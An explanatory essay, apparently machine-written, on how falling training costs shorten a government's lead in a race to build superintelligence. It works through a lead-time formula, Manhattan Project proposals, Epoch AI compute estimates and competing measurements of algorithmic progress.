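# Training Efficiency and a Government's Lead in the Race to Superintelligence

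## What a lead is and how efficiency gains change it

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. A government that ran or backed a project to build one would expect to succeed before its rivals, mainly because it had more computing power. More chips allow larger training runs, which have tended to produce better systems. But the computing power needed for a given result falls every year for everyone who knows the methods, and that can include rivals.

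In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to label the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from that fall in price and works out how it affects the gap between big spenders and small ones. Anyone who had counted in 2017 on being the only party able to afford such a program would have had a few years at most. The worry about superintelligence is similar, at prices about a million times higher. A government spends an enormous sum to get there first, and a rival with a tenth of the chips gets there not long after. Some simple arithmetic can help determine how long the government's lead would last.

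### Compute, efficiency and lead time

"Compute" means computing power used for AI. People measure a stock of hardware in chips, and the work that went into a model in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication). A model's training compute is the total FLOP its developer used to train it.

Training gets cheaper for two reasons. Hardware price-performance, the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, rises as chipmakers improve their products. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it doubles about every two years for the processors that AI developers use. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a model gets from a given number of FLOP, rises when researchers find better methods or better data. Compute efficiency combines the two and measures the capability that a dollar of training buys.

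The difference between hardware and algorithms matters more to governments than to most companies. A company short of money benefits from both cheaper FLOP and better algorithms. A country that export controls prevent from buying the best chips benefits much less from cheaper FLOP, but it can still use published methods. Effective compute is a useful measure here because it leaves out dollars. It is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, so a run of 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the base year's counts as 3 × 10^25. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same device, which it calls an algorithmic multiplier.

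A lead can be measured in two ways. The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the rival's. The lead time is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability and the rival reaching it. The two measures do not always rise and fall together.

### Why capabilities spread while the biggest spender stays ahead

The model that Pilz and colleagues build has two conversions in it. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b, at a rate that depends on hardware price-performance: b = f_h(i). The budget then yields a level of performance p, at a rate that depends on algorithmic efficiency: p = f_a(b). Chained together, these give

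p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

where f_c is compute efficiency. Both component functions improve with time, so f_c does too, and the same money buys more performance next year than it does this year. That is nearly all the mathematics there is. The rest comes from reading the equation in two directions.

As training becomes more efficient, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it. This is the access effect. The performance that a given investment buys also rises, for the leader as well as for the rival. This is the performance effect. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If Mosaic was right, an organisation with half a million dollars could by then train a model as good as GPT-3, and one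 with $4.6 million could train a much better model.

The paper then considers three actors: a large compute investor that spends heavily to push the frontier, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and an individual with a very small one. It supposes that a model acquires some "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. (Performance here is a hard measurement, such as the error rate on test data. A capability is something a model can do in the world, and it may appear rather suddenly while performance improves gradually.) At the start, nobody's budget is enough to reach the threshold. Spending then stays constant while training efficiency improves for all three. As a result, the large investor crosses the threshold at t = 1, the secondary actor at t = 2, and the individual at t = 3.

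Capability X spreads to everyone, but nobody catches the large investor, because it has moved well past X by the time the secondary actor gets there. For states, this means the rival gets only the leader's old system.

That is mostly good news for the leader if superintelligence is just one more point in a long rise in capability. But if superintelligence is itself the Capability X that matters, a threshold beyond which a rival could do the things the leader feared, then being ahead in capability is less reassuring, and the time between t = 1 and t = 2 is what counts. Pilz and colleagues stress this period for dangerous capabilities in general, because it is when a society can prepare its defences before the capability reaches people who will misuse it.

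### What lengthens the lead and what cuts it short

The three-actor story assumes that spending is constant, that every actor gets the same efficiency gains, and that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. The paper later drops all three assumptions, and the results do not all go in the same direction.

Spending has grown, mostly among the leading developers. Training cost $4.6 million for GPT-3 and, by some reports, as much as $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Leaders pull further ahead when they multiply their budgets and others don't. They also benefit from proprietary methods. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing similar about GPT-4 in 2023. Improvements that a developer keeps to itself reach others only through leaks, employees who change jobs, or independent discovery. Some of the largest firms also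 design their own chips and get first use of them.

Espionage helps the rival and can make the whole calculation irrelevant. A state that steals a finished model's parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behavior) needs none of the compute that went into finding them. A leader can also give the parameters away by releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, requires less access than theft does, since a customer's access may be enough.

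Performance ceilings also help whoever is behind. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so even unlimited spending could not improve them much. A leader at a ceiling gains little from the performance effect, while the access effect continues to bring everyone else up to the same level.

Even then, the early leader may keep its position through what Pilz and colleagues call winner-takes-all effects. For example, its customers may find it costly to leave, or it may have economies of scale that a newcomer can't match. Similarly, in zero-sum competition a small margin earns a large reward, as when a trading program slightly faster than its competitor takes the whole trade. A government that races for superintelligence is presumably betting that being first by a little will let it stay first for good. Efficiency gains do not refute that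 bet, but they limit the time the government has to make its lead permanent.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, think that soft ceilings are nearly everywhere. They use a standard scaling law, in which a language model's loss (its error at predicting text) falls with training compute C as 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, so no amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. They then compare a frontier developer with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 and never raises its budget. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, but only the frontier developer also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. With these numbers, the difference in loss between them grows for a little over three years, then shrinks toward zero as both losses approach 1.7.

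How bad this is for anyone who hopes to buy a lasting lead depends a great deal on the choice of loss as the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the same group, proves that the gap closes in the long run on any measure with an upper bound. On a measure without one, under fairly mild conditions, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow. Chess has measures of both kinds. A cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so extra compute no longer improves results against humans, but it may keep improving results against other engines for a long time. The paper concludes that, for bounded capabilities, restricting a rival's compute delays the rival but does not stop it.

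Superintelligence fits awkwardly into this scheme. Its definition, "far exceeds the best humans," sets a bounded threshold that a rival with growing effective compute will eventually cross too. But what two superintelligences could do against each other has no obvious upper limit, so a government's compute could still matter a lot after its rival reaches superintelligence.

### Turning a compute ratio into months

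The lead time itself takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the leader reaches some capability at the moment when its effective compute is E. The rival is r times behind, so it has E/r. Suppose also that the rival's effective compute grows by a factor G each year. After T years it has (E/r) × G^T. The rival draws level with the leader's achievement when that equals E, which happens when G^T = r. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

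T = ln(r) / ln(G)

If the rival's stock of chips and the share it uses for training both stay constant, G is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. More exactly, G is what forecasters call catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. If the rival also adds chips, the growth factors for chips and efficiency multiply.

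RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts US compute capacity at roughly ten times China's, which gives r = 10. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts a rough estimate that efficiency grows threefold a year. At that rate, if the rival's chips stay constant, T is 2.303 / 1.099 years, or about 25 months. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead, T would be exactly one year. With threefold efficiency growth and a rival that also doubled its chips annually, G would be 6 and the rival would arrive in about 15 months.

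| Compute ratio r | Lead time if G = 3 | Lead time if G = 5 | Lead time if G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 50 months | 34 months | 24 months |

Extending a lead takes large increases in compute. Going from ten times the rival's compute to a hundred times only doubles the lead. To gain one more year, a leader must multiply its compute advantage by G, which means three times the compute when efficiency grows threefold a year and ten times when it grows tenfold. The formula also agrees with a rule of thumb from outside the academic literature. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which corresponds to a G between about 3 and 10.

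The formula doesn't include the leader's own growth rate, so when both sides speed up equally, the lead in time shrinks even though the ratio between them stays the same. If that ratio is ten, the rival stays 25 months behind when both sides improve threefold a year, but only 12 months behind when both improve tenfold a year. Similarly, two cars ten kilometres apart on a motorway are twelve minutes apart at 50 kilometres an hour and six minutes apart at 100.

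Whether this should trouble the leader depends on what the lead is for. If the leader wants to have the stronger system at every moment, the ratio matters, and faster progress for both sides doesn't change it. If the leader wants time, for example to test a dangerous system properly, harden its infrastructure or negotiate a treaty before the rival has the same thing, then faster progress shortens the lead even when the rival does nothing clever. Some of the work that needs this time, such as passing laws and building facilities, doesn't speed up threefold when training algorithms do.

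Lead time can also grow while a gap in performance shrinks. With the growth factors of Gundlach and colleagues, the meek developer's effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year, and the frontier developer's extra spending widens the ratio between their effective compute by a factor of 3.57 a year. By the formula, the meek developer falls about 11 months further behind each year, even though its loss converges on the frontier developer's. A claim that the gap is closing or widening therefore needs to specify whether it means time or performance.

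Choosing r also takes care, because the formula compares two training projects, and the ratio of national compute totals can badly overstate the ratio between them. AI Futures Project's *why america wins* asks why five times the compute should give the United States a lead of only three to six months. Under the formula, a ratio of five gives a six-month lead if efficiency grows 25-fold a year, and a three-month lead if it grows over 600-fold. Part of the essay's explanation is that many companies, along with uses other than AI, share each country's chips. A government that merged several companies' chips into a single project could therefore raise r without making any new chips.

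### What the formula takes for granted

As worked above, the formula assumes that the rival learns of every improvement as soon as the leader does, which usually isn't the case. If each improvement reaches the rival d months late, and its chips are constant, then d adds directly to the lead time. A six-month delay turns 25 months into 31 and 12 months into 18. Secrecy therefore extends the lead by a larger proportion when progress is fast. It also helps more when the rival cannot rediscover what the leader conceals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that catches up partly through diffusion and partly through its own research. In that model, a shortage of compute slows the final part of the catch-up, after the follower has used all the ideas it can borrow.

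The formula also treats an efficiency gain as worth the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) represents capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. A scale-invariant improvement, the kind the formula assumes, raises the whole line so that everyone gains equally, while a scale-dependent one makes the line steeper, so those with the most compute gain the most.

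There is decent evidence that the big improvements have been the kind that save more as training runs grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods and measured how much compute each method saved. Most changes saved less than half, at every size they tried. The exception was the move from the LSTM, the standard design before 2017, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saved more the larger the run. They estimate that progress between 2012 and 2023 reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360 for a developer working at the scale of a notable 2023 model, and perhaps 20 for one working at 10^16 FLOP. These are long extrapolations from models of under 30 million parameters, and the totals are sensitive to how fast the savings grew with scale in the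 experiments.

Even at face value, the finding helps a leading government less than it might seem to, because the two developers in that comparison are about a million-fold apart in compute. If the penalty is spread evenly over that range, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute falls behind by a little over twofold, and that takes eleven years to build up. A rival state would therefore face a much smaller disadvantage than a hobbyist would. The bias toward large scales is also not necessarily inherent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit ever-larger runs because those were the runs they were doing. A country stuck with fewer chips would have every reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs.

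Last, the formula makes capability depend only on effective compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested something close to this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split the differences in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, into parts due to training compute, progress shared across the field, the developer, and the individual model. At the frontier, where a race for superintelligence would take place, training compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. This supports the formula, but the evidence is limited to one benchmark and to models that are now well over a year old.

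The differences between individual models are less reassuring for a leader. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile turned compute into scores 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. Some of that spread must come from models built for narrow purposes, and some from noise in the estimates. But the spread is well over tenfold, so a leader could lose a tenfold advantage through one mediocre training run, and a rival with one very good run might catch up without waiting 25 months, or even 12.

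## Proposals for a government "Manhattan Project" and the lead it would need

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting how superintelligence would arrive and how the American government would take charge of it. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he expects a government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expects an "intelligence explosion" soon afterwards, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, and superintelligence by 2030.

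Aschenbrenner imagines something like a joint venture between the government and the AI companies rather than outright nationalisation. The companies would work for the Department of Defense roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. In his scenario, the leading developers merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. He wants the government involved mainly because he thinks no private company could keep its secrets from China once Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. He also doesn't want a chief executive to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

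That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made a similar idea its first recommendation. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a human. But the commission said such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to have the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation does not specify how far ahead of China the United States needs to be.

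### What Washington has done since

As of early December 2026, the American government has announced no project of its own to build superintelligence. Private companies own the frontier compute and decide what to train on it. The government could in principle run a secret project (Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president didn't know about the original Manhattan Project), but one large enough to lead would need chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide.

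Officials have been quicker to use the Manhattan Project's name than to adopt a plan like it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). The Genesis Mission followed that November. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, describes it as a program that applies AI to science across 15 federal agencies and the national laboratories. According to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), AI developers have committed $2.4 billion in compute to the program. That is about 2 percent of what a project on the Manhattan Project's scale would spend in a year.

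In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord on oversight with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX on December 3 to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, but none of these terms transfers chips between companies.

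President Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The name is misleading because an executive order had just told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. It will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* A month later the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, as reported in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The government has therefore begun to help with security, which was Aschenbrenner's main concern, but has left the chips with their current owners.

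### How large a national project could get

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that a government project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest model in July 2025, when they wrote. They assume that the government pools private companies' compute and that total investment reaches the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program had at its peak. The estimate was published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

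They reach it by two routes. The first starts from money. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and Apollo-era NASA cost 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Suppose the project spends the larger sum in each of three years, with 80 percent of it going on hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip supplies 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each dollar, and Berg and Ho let that figure improve 1.3-fold a year. The chips then run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, with a less precise number format that doubles the speed:

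0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10^9 × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The second route is to count the chips that American companies would buy anyway. Berg and Ho use Nvidia's sales to estimate that the country already has $99 billion of AI hardware, and they expect it to add about $230 billion more each year. Together, this is equivalent to 27 million H100s, which could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

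The two routes give similar results because companies were already on course to spend about as much as the Apollo program did. A government would therefore add less by buying chips than by using them all to train one model. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring future training runs forward by about a year.

A government can help the project get electricity. The 27 million chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. Berg and Ho don't think this would stop the project. Power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act would let the government put its own orders first.

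The calculations come with serious caveats, though. If a war over Taiwan prompted the project, it could also cut off the supply of chips. Developers usually scale up through a series of smaller trial runs, which take time however much money is available. The first calculation was also based on spending that would start in 2025, which did not happen. But companies have kept buying chips, so a government could still pool them.

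Under the lead-time formula, a fourfold or fivefold increase in the compute ratio adds 15 to 18 months to the lead if training efficiency grows threefold a year, and 7 or 8 months if it grows tenfold. Both estimates assume that the rival does not respond by adding or pooling chips.

### What the lead is for, and how long it should be

Aschenbrenner calls two years a "healthy lead" and thinks that two months would leave no margin for safety. He thinks the leader might need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that it can still control its systems, or to give much of its compute to safety research. It would also need time to build defences against superhuman hacking, drone swarms and engineered diseases before anyone else could produce these threats.

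He also expects the leader to turn its capability into power. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. If superintelligence compresses decades of military research into a few years, he argues, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. The United States would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted limits on what it builds.

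Aschenbrenner offers two years as a round number ("say 2 years") rather than deriving it, but it fits his other estimates fairly well. He thinks American algorithms could soon be worth a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. A tenfold advantage lasts 25 months if efficiency grows threefold a year, and a hundredfold advantage lasts 24 months if it grows tenfold. But this advantage consists of secrets, and he believes someone could explain the essential ones in an hour's phone call, so the two-year lead could be lost very quickly.

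Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests in *2028* (May 2026) that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The lead would let democracies set the rules for AI, reduce the pressure on companies to skip safety measures, and strengthen the United States' position in safety talks with China. To secure it, Washington would have to close loopholes in its export controls and stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. Anthropic competes with the companies that these measures would restrict. It cites an estimate that with stronger controls America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That ratio gives a lead of 24 months if training efficiency grows 3.3-fold a year, and 12 months if it grows 11-fold, so the range is at least reasonable.

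The compute ratio that each length requires depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows:

| Lead time | Who mentions it | Ratio needed if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Ratio needed if it grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Aschenbrenner, as far too short | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | Aschenbrenner, as the length of one safety pause | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | Anthropic, low end | 3 | 10 |
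| 24 months | Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" and Anthropic's high end | 9 | 100 |

With the roughly tenfold advantage that RAND attributes to the United States, a two-year lead is feasible in the slower case but not in the faster one. Time spent on one purpose is also unavailable for the others. For example, a government with a 12-month lead that pauses for six months to check its systems has six months left for defences and diplomacy.

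Anthropic argues that efficiency gains should widen the lead of the side with more chips, rather than let China catch up, because better algorithms come from experiments and experiments need compute. This is right about who will discover more, but whether the lead grows also depends on how long it takes China to obtain the discoveries. Anthropic attributes China's position close behind partly to distillation. The same condition applies to an intelligence explosion. The formula uses the rival's growth rate, so rapid discoveries by the leader's AI systems don't shorten its lead unless the rival obtains those discoveries or steals the systems that make them.

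### The atomic bomb as a comparison

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, on August 29, 1949. The American lead was about twice as long as the longest in the table, even though espionage had shortened it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

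Even with the drawings, Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build a reactor to convert it into plutonium, and their first production reactor started only in 1948. The American bomb had used about six kilograms of plutonium, and the Soviet copy needed about the same. If the requirement had fallen threefold a year, the rate one rough estimate gives for training compute, a bomb in 1949 would have needed about 75 grams, which a small pilot reactor could have made. Later designs used less plutonium, but the amount fell far more slowly.

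A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, finds the nuclear analogy "pretty valid" because outsiders can monitor the hard part of each technology, which is isotope enrichment for bombs and a huge training cluster for AI. The analogy seems right for any one year but weaker over several. The same commenter describes efficiency advances as "divisors" on the cost of the cluster, and uranium enrichment had no divisor that grew severalfold every year.

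Theft would also help a rival more than it did in the 1940s. Fuchs could pass on only instructions for building a bomb, but a spy who copied a superintelligence's parameters would have the finished system and need only enough chips to run it. Gibbons also points out that nobody ever released a nuclear weapon to the public. AI companies do sell access to their best systems, which rivals can then distill.

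Aschenbrenner is encouraged by the system of treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons that American power backed after the Second World War. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't open for signature until 1968, after five countries had tested a bomb, so America's four-year monopoly had not been enough to secure such a treaty. He would answer that superintelligence could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces and would give its owner far more bargaining power than the bomb did. If so, a shorter lead might be enough, but this is a guess, since superintelligence doesn't exist.

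### Would a project slow the leader or provoke the rival?

Opponents of government control think it would damage what it is meant to protect. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats proposals for central management or ownership as a familiar reaction to every major new technology. The original Manhattan Project gives this worry some support. According to Aschenbrenner, Einstein's warning reached the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and the full effort began only in December 1941. Leo Szilard, who had drafted the warning, thought that slow officials had delayed the work by at least a year.

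An AI project would have delays of its own. Several rival companies would have to merge, and their researchers would have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Some researchers would presumably refuse. The companies also pay for chips partly with revenue from customers, which the project would lose if it took over the chips serving them.

Each month of delay shortens the lead by a month. If efficiency grows threefold a year, pooling adds 15 to 18 months to the lead, so the government could lose a year to the merger and still gain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, pooling adds only 7 or 8 months, and the same delay would leave the country worse off than if it had done nothing. The case for pooling is therefore weakest when efficiency grows fastest, which is also when the leader most needs the time.

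Aschenbrenner replies that the government should start a couple of years early, and that private contractors would still do most of the work. His better reply is that a theft could wipe out the lead, so preventing one may justify some loss of speed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national effort would require, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. If that is even partly true, protection may be worth more than pooling, but the government can protect companies without merging them.

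The other danger is that the rival responds by pooling its own chips, though in the AI 2027 scenario China pools its chips before the United States pools any. If pooling also multiplies the compute of the largest Chinese project by a factor of four or five, the compute ratio returns to its starting value. The United States then gains no lead time, and both countries reach dangerous capabilities sooner. A single large site is also a tempting target for sabotage, and Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives to disable an enemy's clusters before the enemy gets too far ahead.

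He answers that China will mobilise whatever the United States does, once it grasps what is at stake. In that case the Americans would need to pool their chips just to avoid losing ground. But there is little evidence that Beijing has already decided to mobilise. Anthropic puts China's investment in AI and semiconductors at tens of billions of dollars, while an American project on the scale of Apollo would spend $244 billion in one year. If Beijing has not yet committed itself, it could well do so as soon as Washington announced a Manhattan Project.

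## Measurements of how fast training gets cheaper

The lead-time formula depends on how much the compute needed to match a given AI system falls each year, which nobody knows well. Published estimates for language models range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. A government with ten times its rival's compute has a lead of about two years at the low estimate and about seven months at the high one.

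Every estimate needs each model's release date, its training compute and some measure of its capability. Developers often keep the compute secret. Capability is hard to compare across years, because early models all score zero on a hard mathematics test and recent ones all get nearly everything right on an easy one. Researchers therefore work with fewer models than they would like. A researcher who worked on some of the estimates described their error bars as "almost comically wide" in an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter.

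### Three estimates

The best-known estimate, that training becomes about three times more efficient each year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and his colleagues fitted an equation to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, linking a model's size, training data and release date to its skill at predicting text. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given level of skill had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction in total. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason through a problem.

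The well-known threefold figure is uncertain. With newer data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, according to Epoch AI. The equation also assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. According to the Epoch essay, real progress might be as much as nine times slower.

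*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which came out in December 2025, deals with the worn-out benchmarks by combining many of them. It uses 1,324 scores that 179 models earned on 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark gets a difficulty number. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it, and a more capable model should score higher. (Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of these capability numbers as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI.)

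The paper then separates the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. It relates a model's capability C to its training compute F by

C = k × ln(F) + b

where k is the payoff from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and his co-authors compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama family. On average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that wanted the same gain from compute alone would have had to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

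That sixfold figure is fragile because k depends on only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone imply fourfold progress a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Results from other methods also vary, from roughly threefold when k is estimated from all the models at once to twentyfold with an ordinary regression.

The highest estimate appears in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. For models released between 2023 and 2025, Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He then set a threshold every five points on the index.

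For each score threshold, Scher identified the first model to reach it and every later model that did so with less compute than any before. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates. For a score of 40, six models set records between January and September 2025, and the line falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, which means the compute needed was falling about 16.5-fold a year.

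The yearly saving varies widely across the twelve lines. It is about 9-fold at a score of 20, 210-fold at 25, 30,000-fold at 45 and 2-fold at 50. The median is 16-fold. Scher also averaged the lines on the logarithmic scale, with weights he chose, and got 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. Without the line at 45, the same weights would give about 25-fold.

As a check, Scher compared two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed falls roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model costs more to run because it generates much more text, including long reasoning before it answers.

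Scher forecast a twentyfold improvement for the following year, also taking earlier studies into account. He gave an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

### Objections to the sixtyfold figure

In the comments on Scher's post, one of the readers who challenged his estimate suspected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. Many people believe that the developers of both used a great deal of compute to make up for mediocre methods, which would make later models look very efficient by comparison. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the average had fallen a lot for the removal of only two models.

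Grok 3 shows how the method can go wrong. It was the first model to score 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less compute. As Scher acknowledges, nobody had improved training methods tenfold in that week. Still, the line at 45 stays very steep without Grok 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a similar case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is an improvement by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, per year.

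The same commenter argued that the scores overstate how good newer models are, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both as important limitations but has no correction for either. Both make progress look faster than it is.

Scher and the commenter disagreed more about reasoning. Later models are more likely to have been trained to reason at length, which raises their scores. Scher replied that this is algorithmic progress, as the move to the transformer was. The commenter answered that training compute used to be a good measure of the compute a capability requires, but that reasoning models shift some of that compute from training to use. Scher thinks this matters little for the most dangerous uses, since running a model is cheap compared with what a hostile group could spend. He cites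 a paper in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

For a race between governments, the commenter has the stronger argument. A state that builds a superintelligence will want to run many copies of it, and a rival that can train the same system but run only a few copies hasn't fully caught up.

The commenter's broadest complaint was that a reliable method shouldn't give such different answers. When Scher used only the models with the best compute estimates, the lines ranged from 1.2-fold to 19,000-fold a year. Scher replied that most of the results were still well above the threefold rate he had previously believed, and the commenter agreed that threefold was too low for progress of this kind.

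DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, scored about 66 on the index in September 2025 after roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher forecast that a year later someone would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and the commenter forecast about a thirteenth. They disagreed about the method, but their forecasts differed by less than a factor of two. The commenter added that the index would probably overstate the real progress.

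### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Frontier progress is how much better the best systems would become from better methods alone, if compute stayed the same. It is hard to measure because it requires knowing what an enormous training run with old methods would have achieved, and usually nobody did that run. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is easier to observe.

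The correct input to the lead-time formula is the rate of catch-up progress, which may well be higher than the rate of progress at the frontier. This is because followers know that the leader's result is achievable, may know how the leader achieved it, and can distill the leader's models.

Catch-up rates already include the gains from distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of BERT, the larger model it was distilled from, with 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. A catch-up estimate would record that as a saving of more than thirtyfold, because it includes only the compute used to train DistilBERT and not the compute used to train BERT. Multiplying a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year by a further factor for distillation therefore counts distillation twice.

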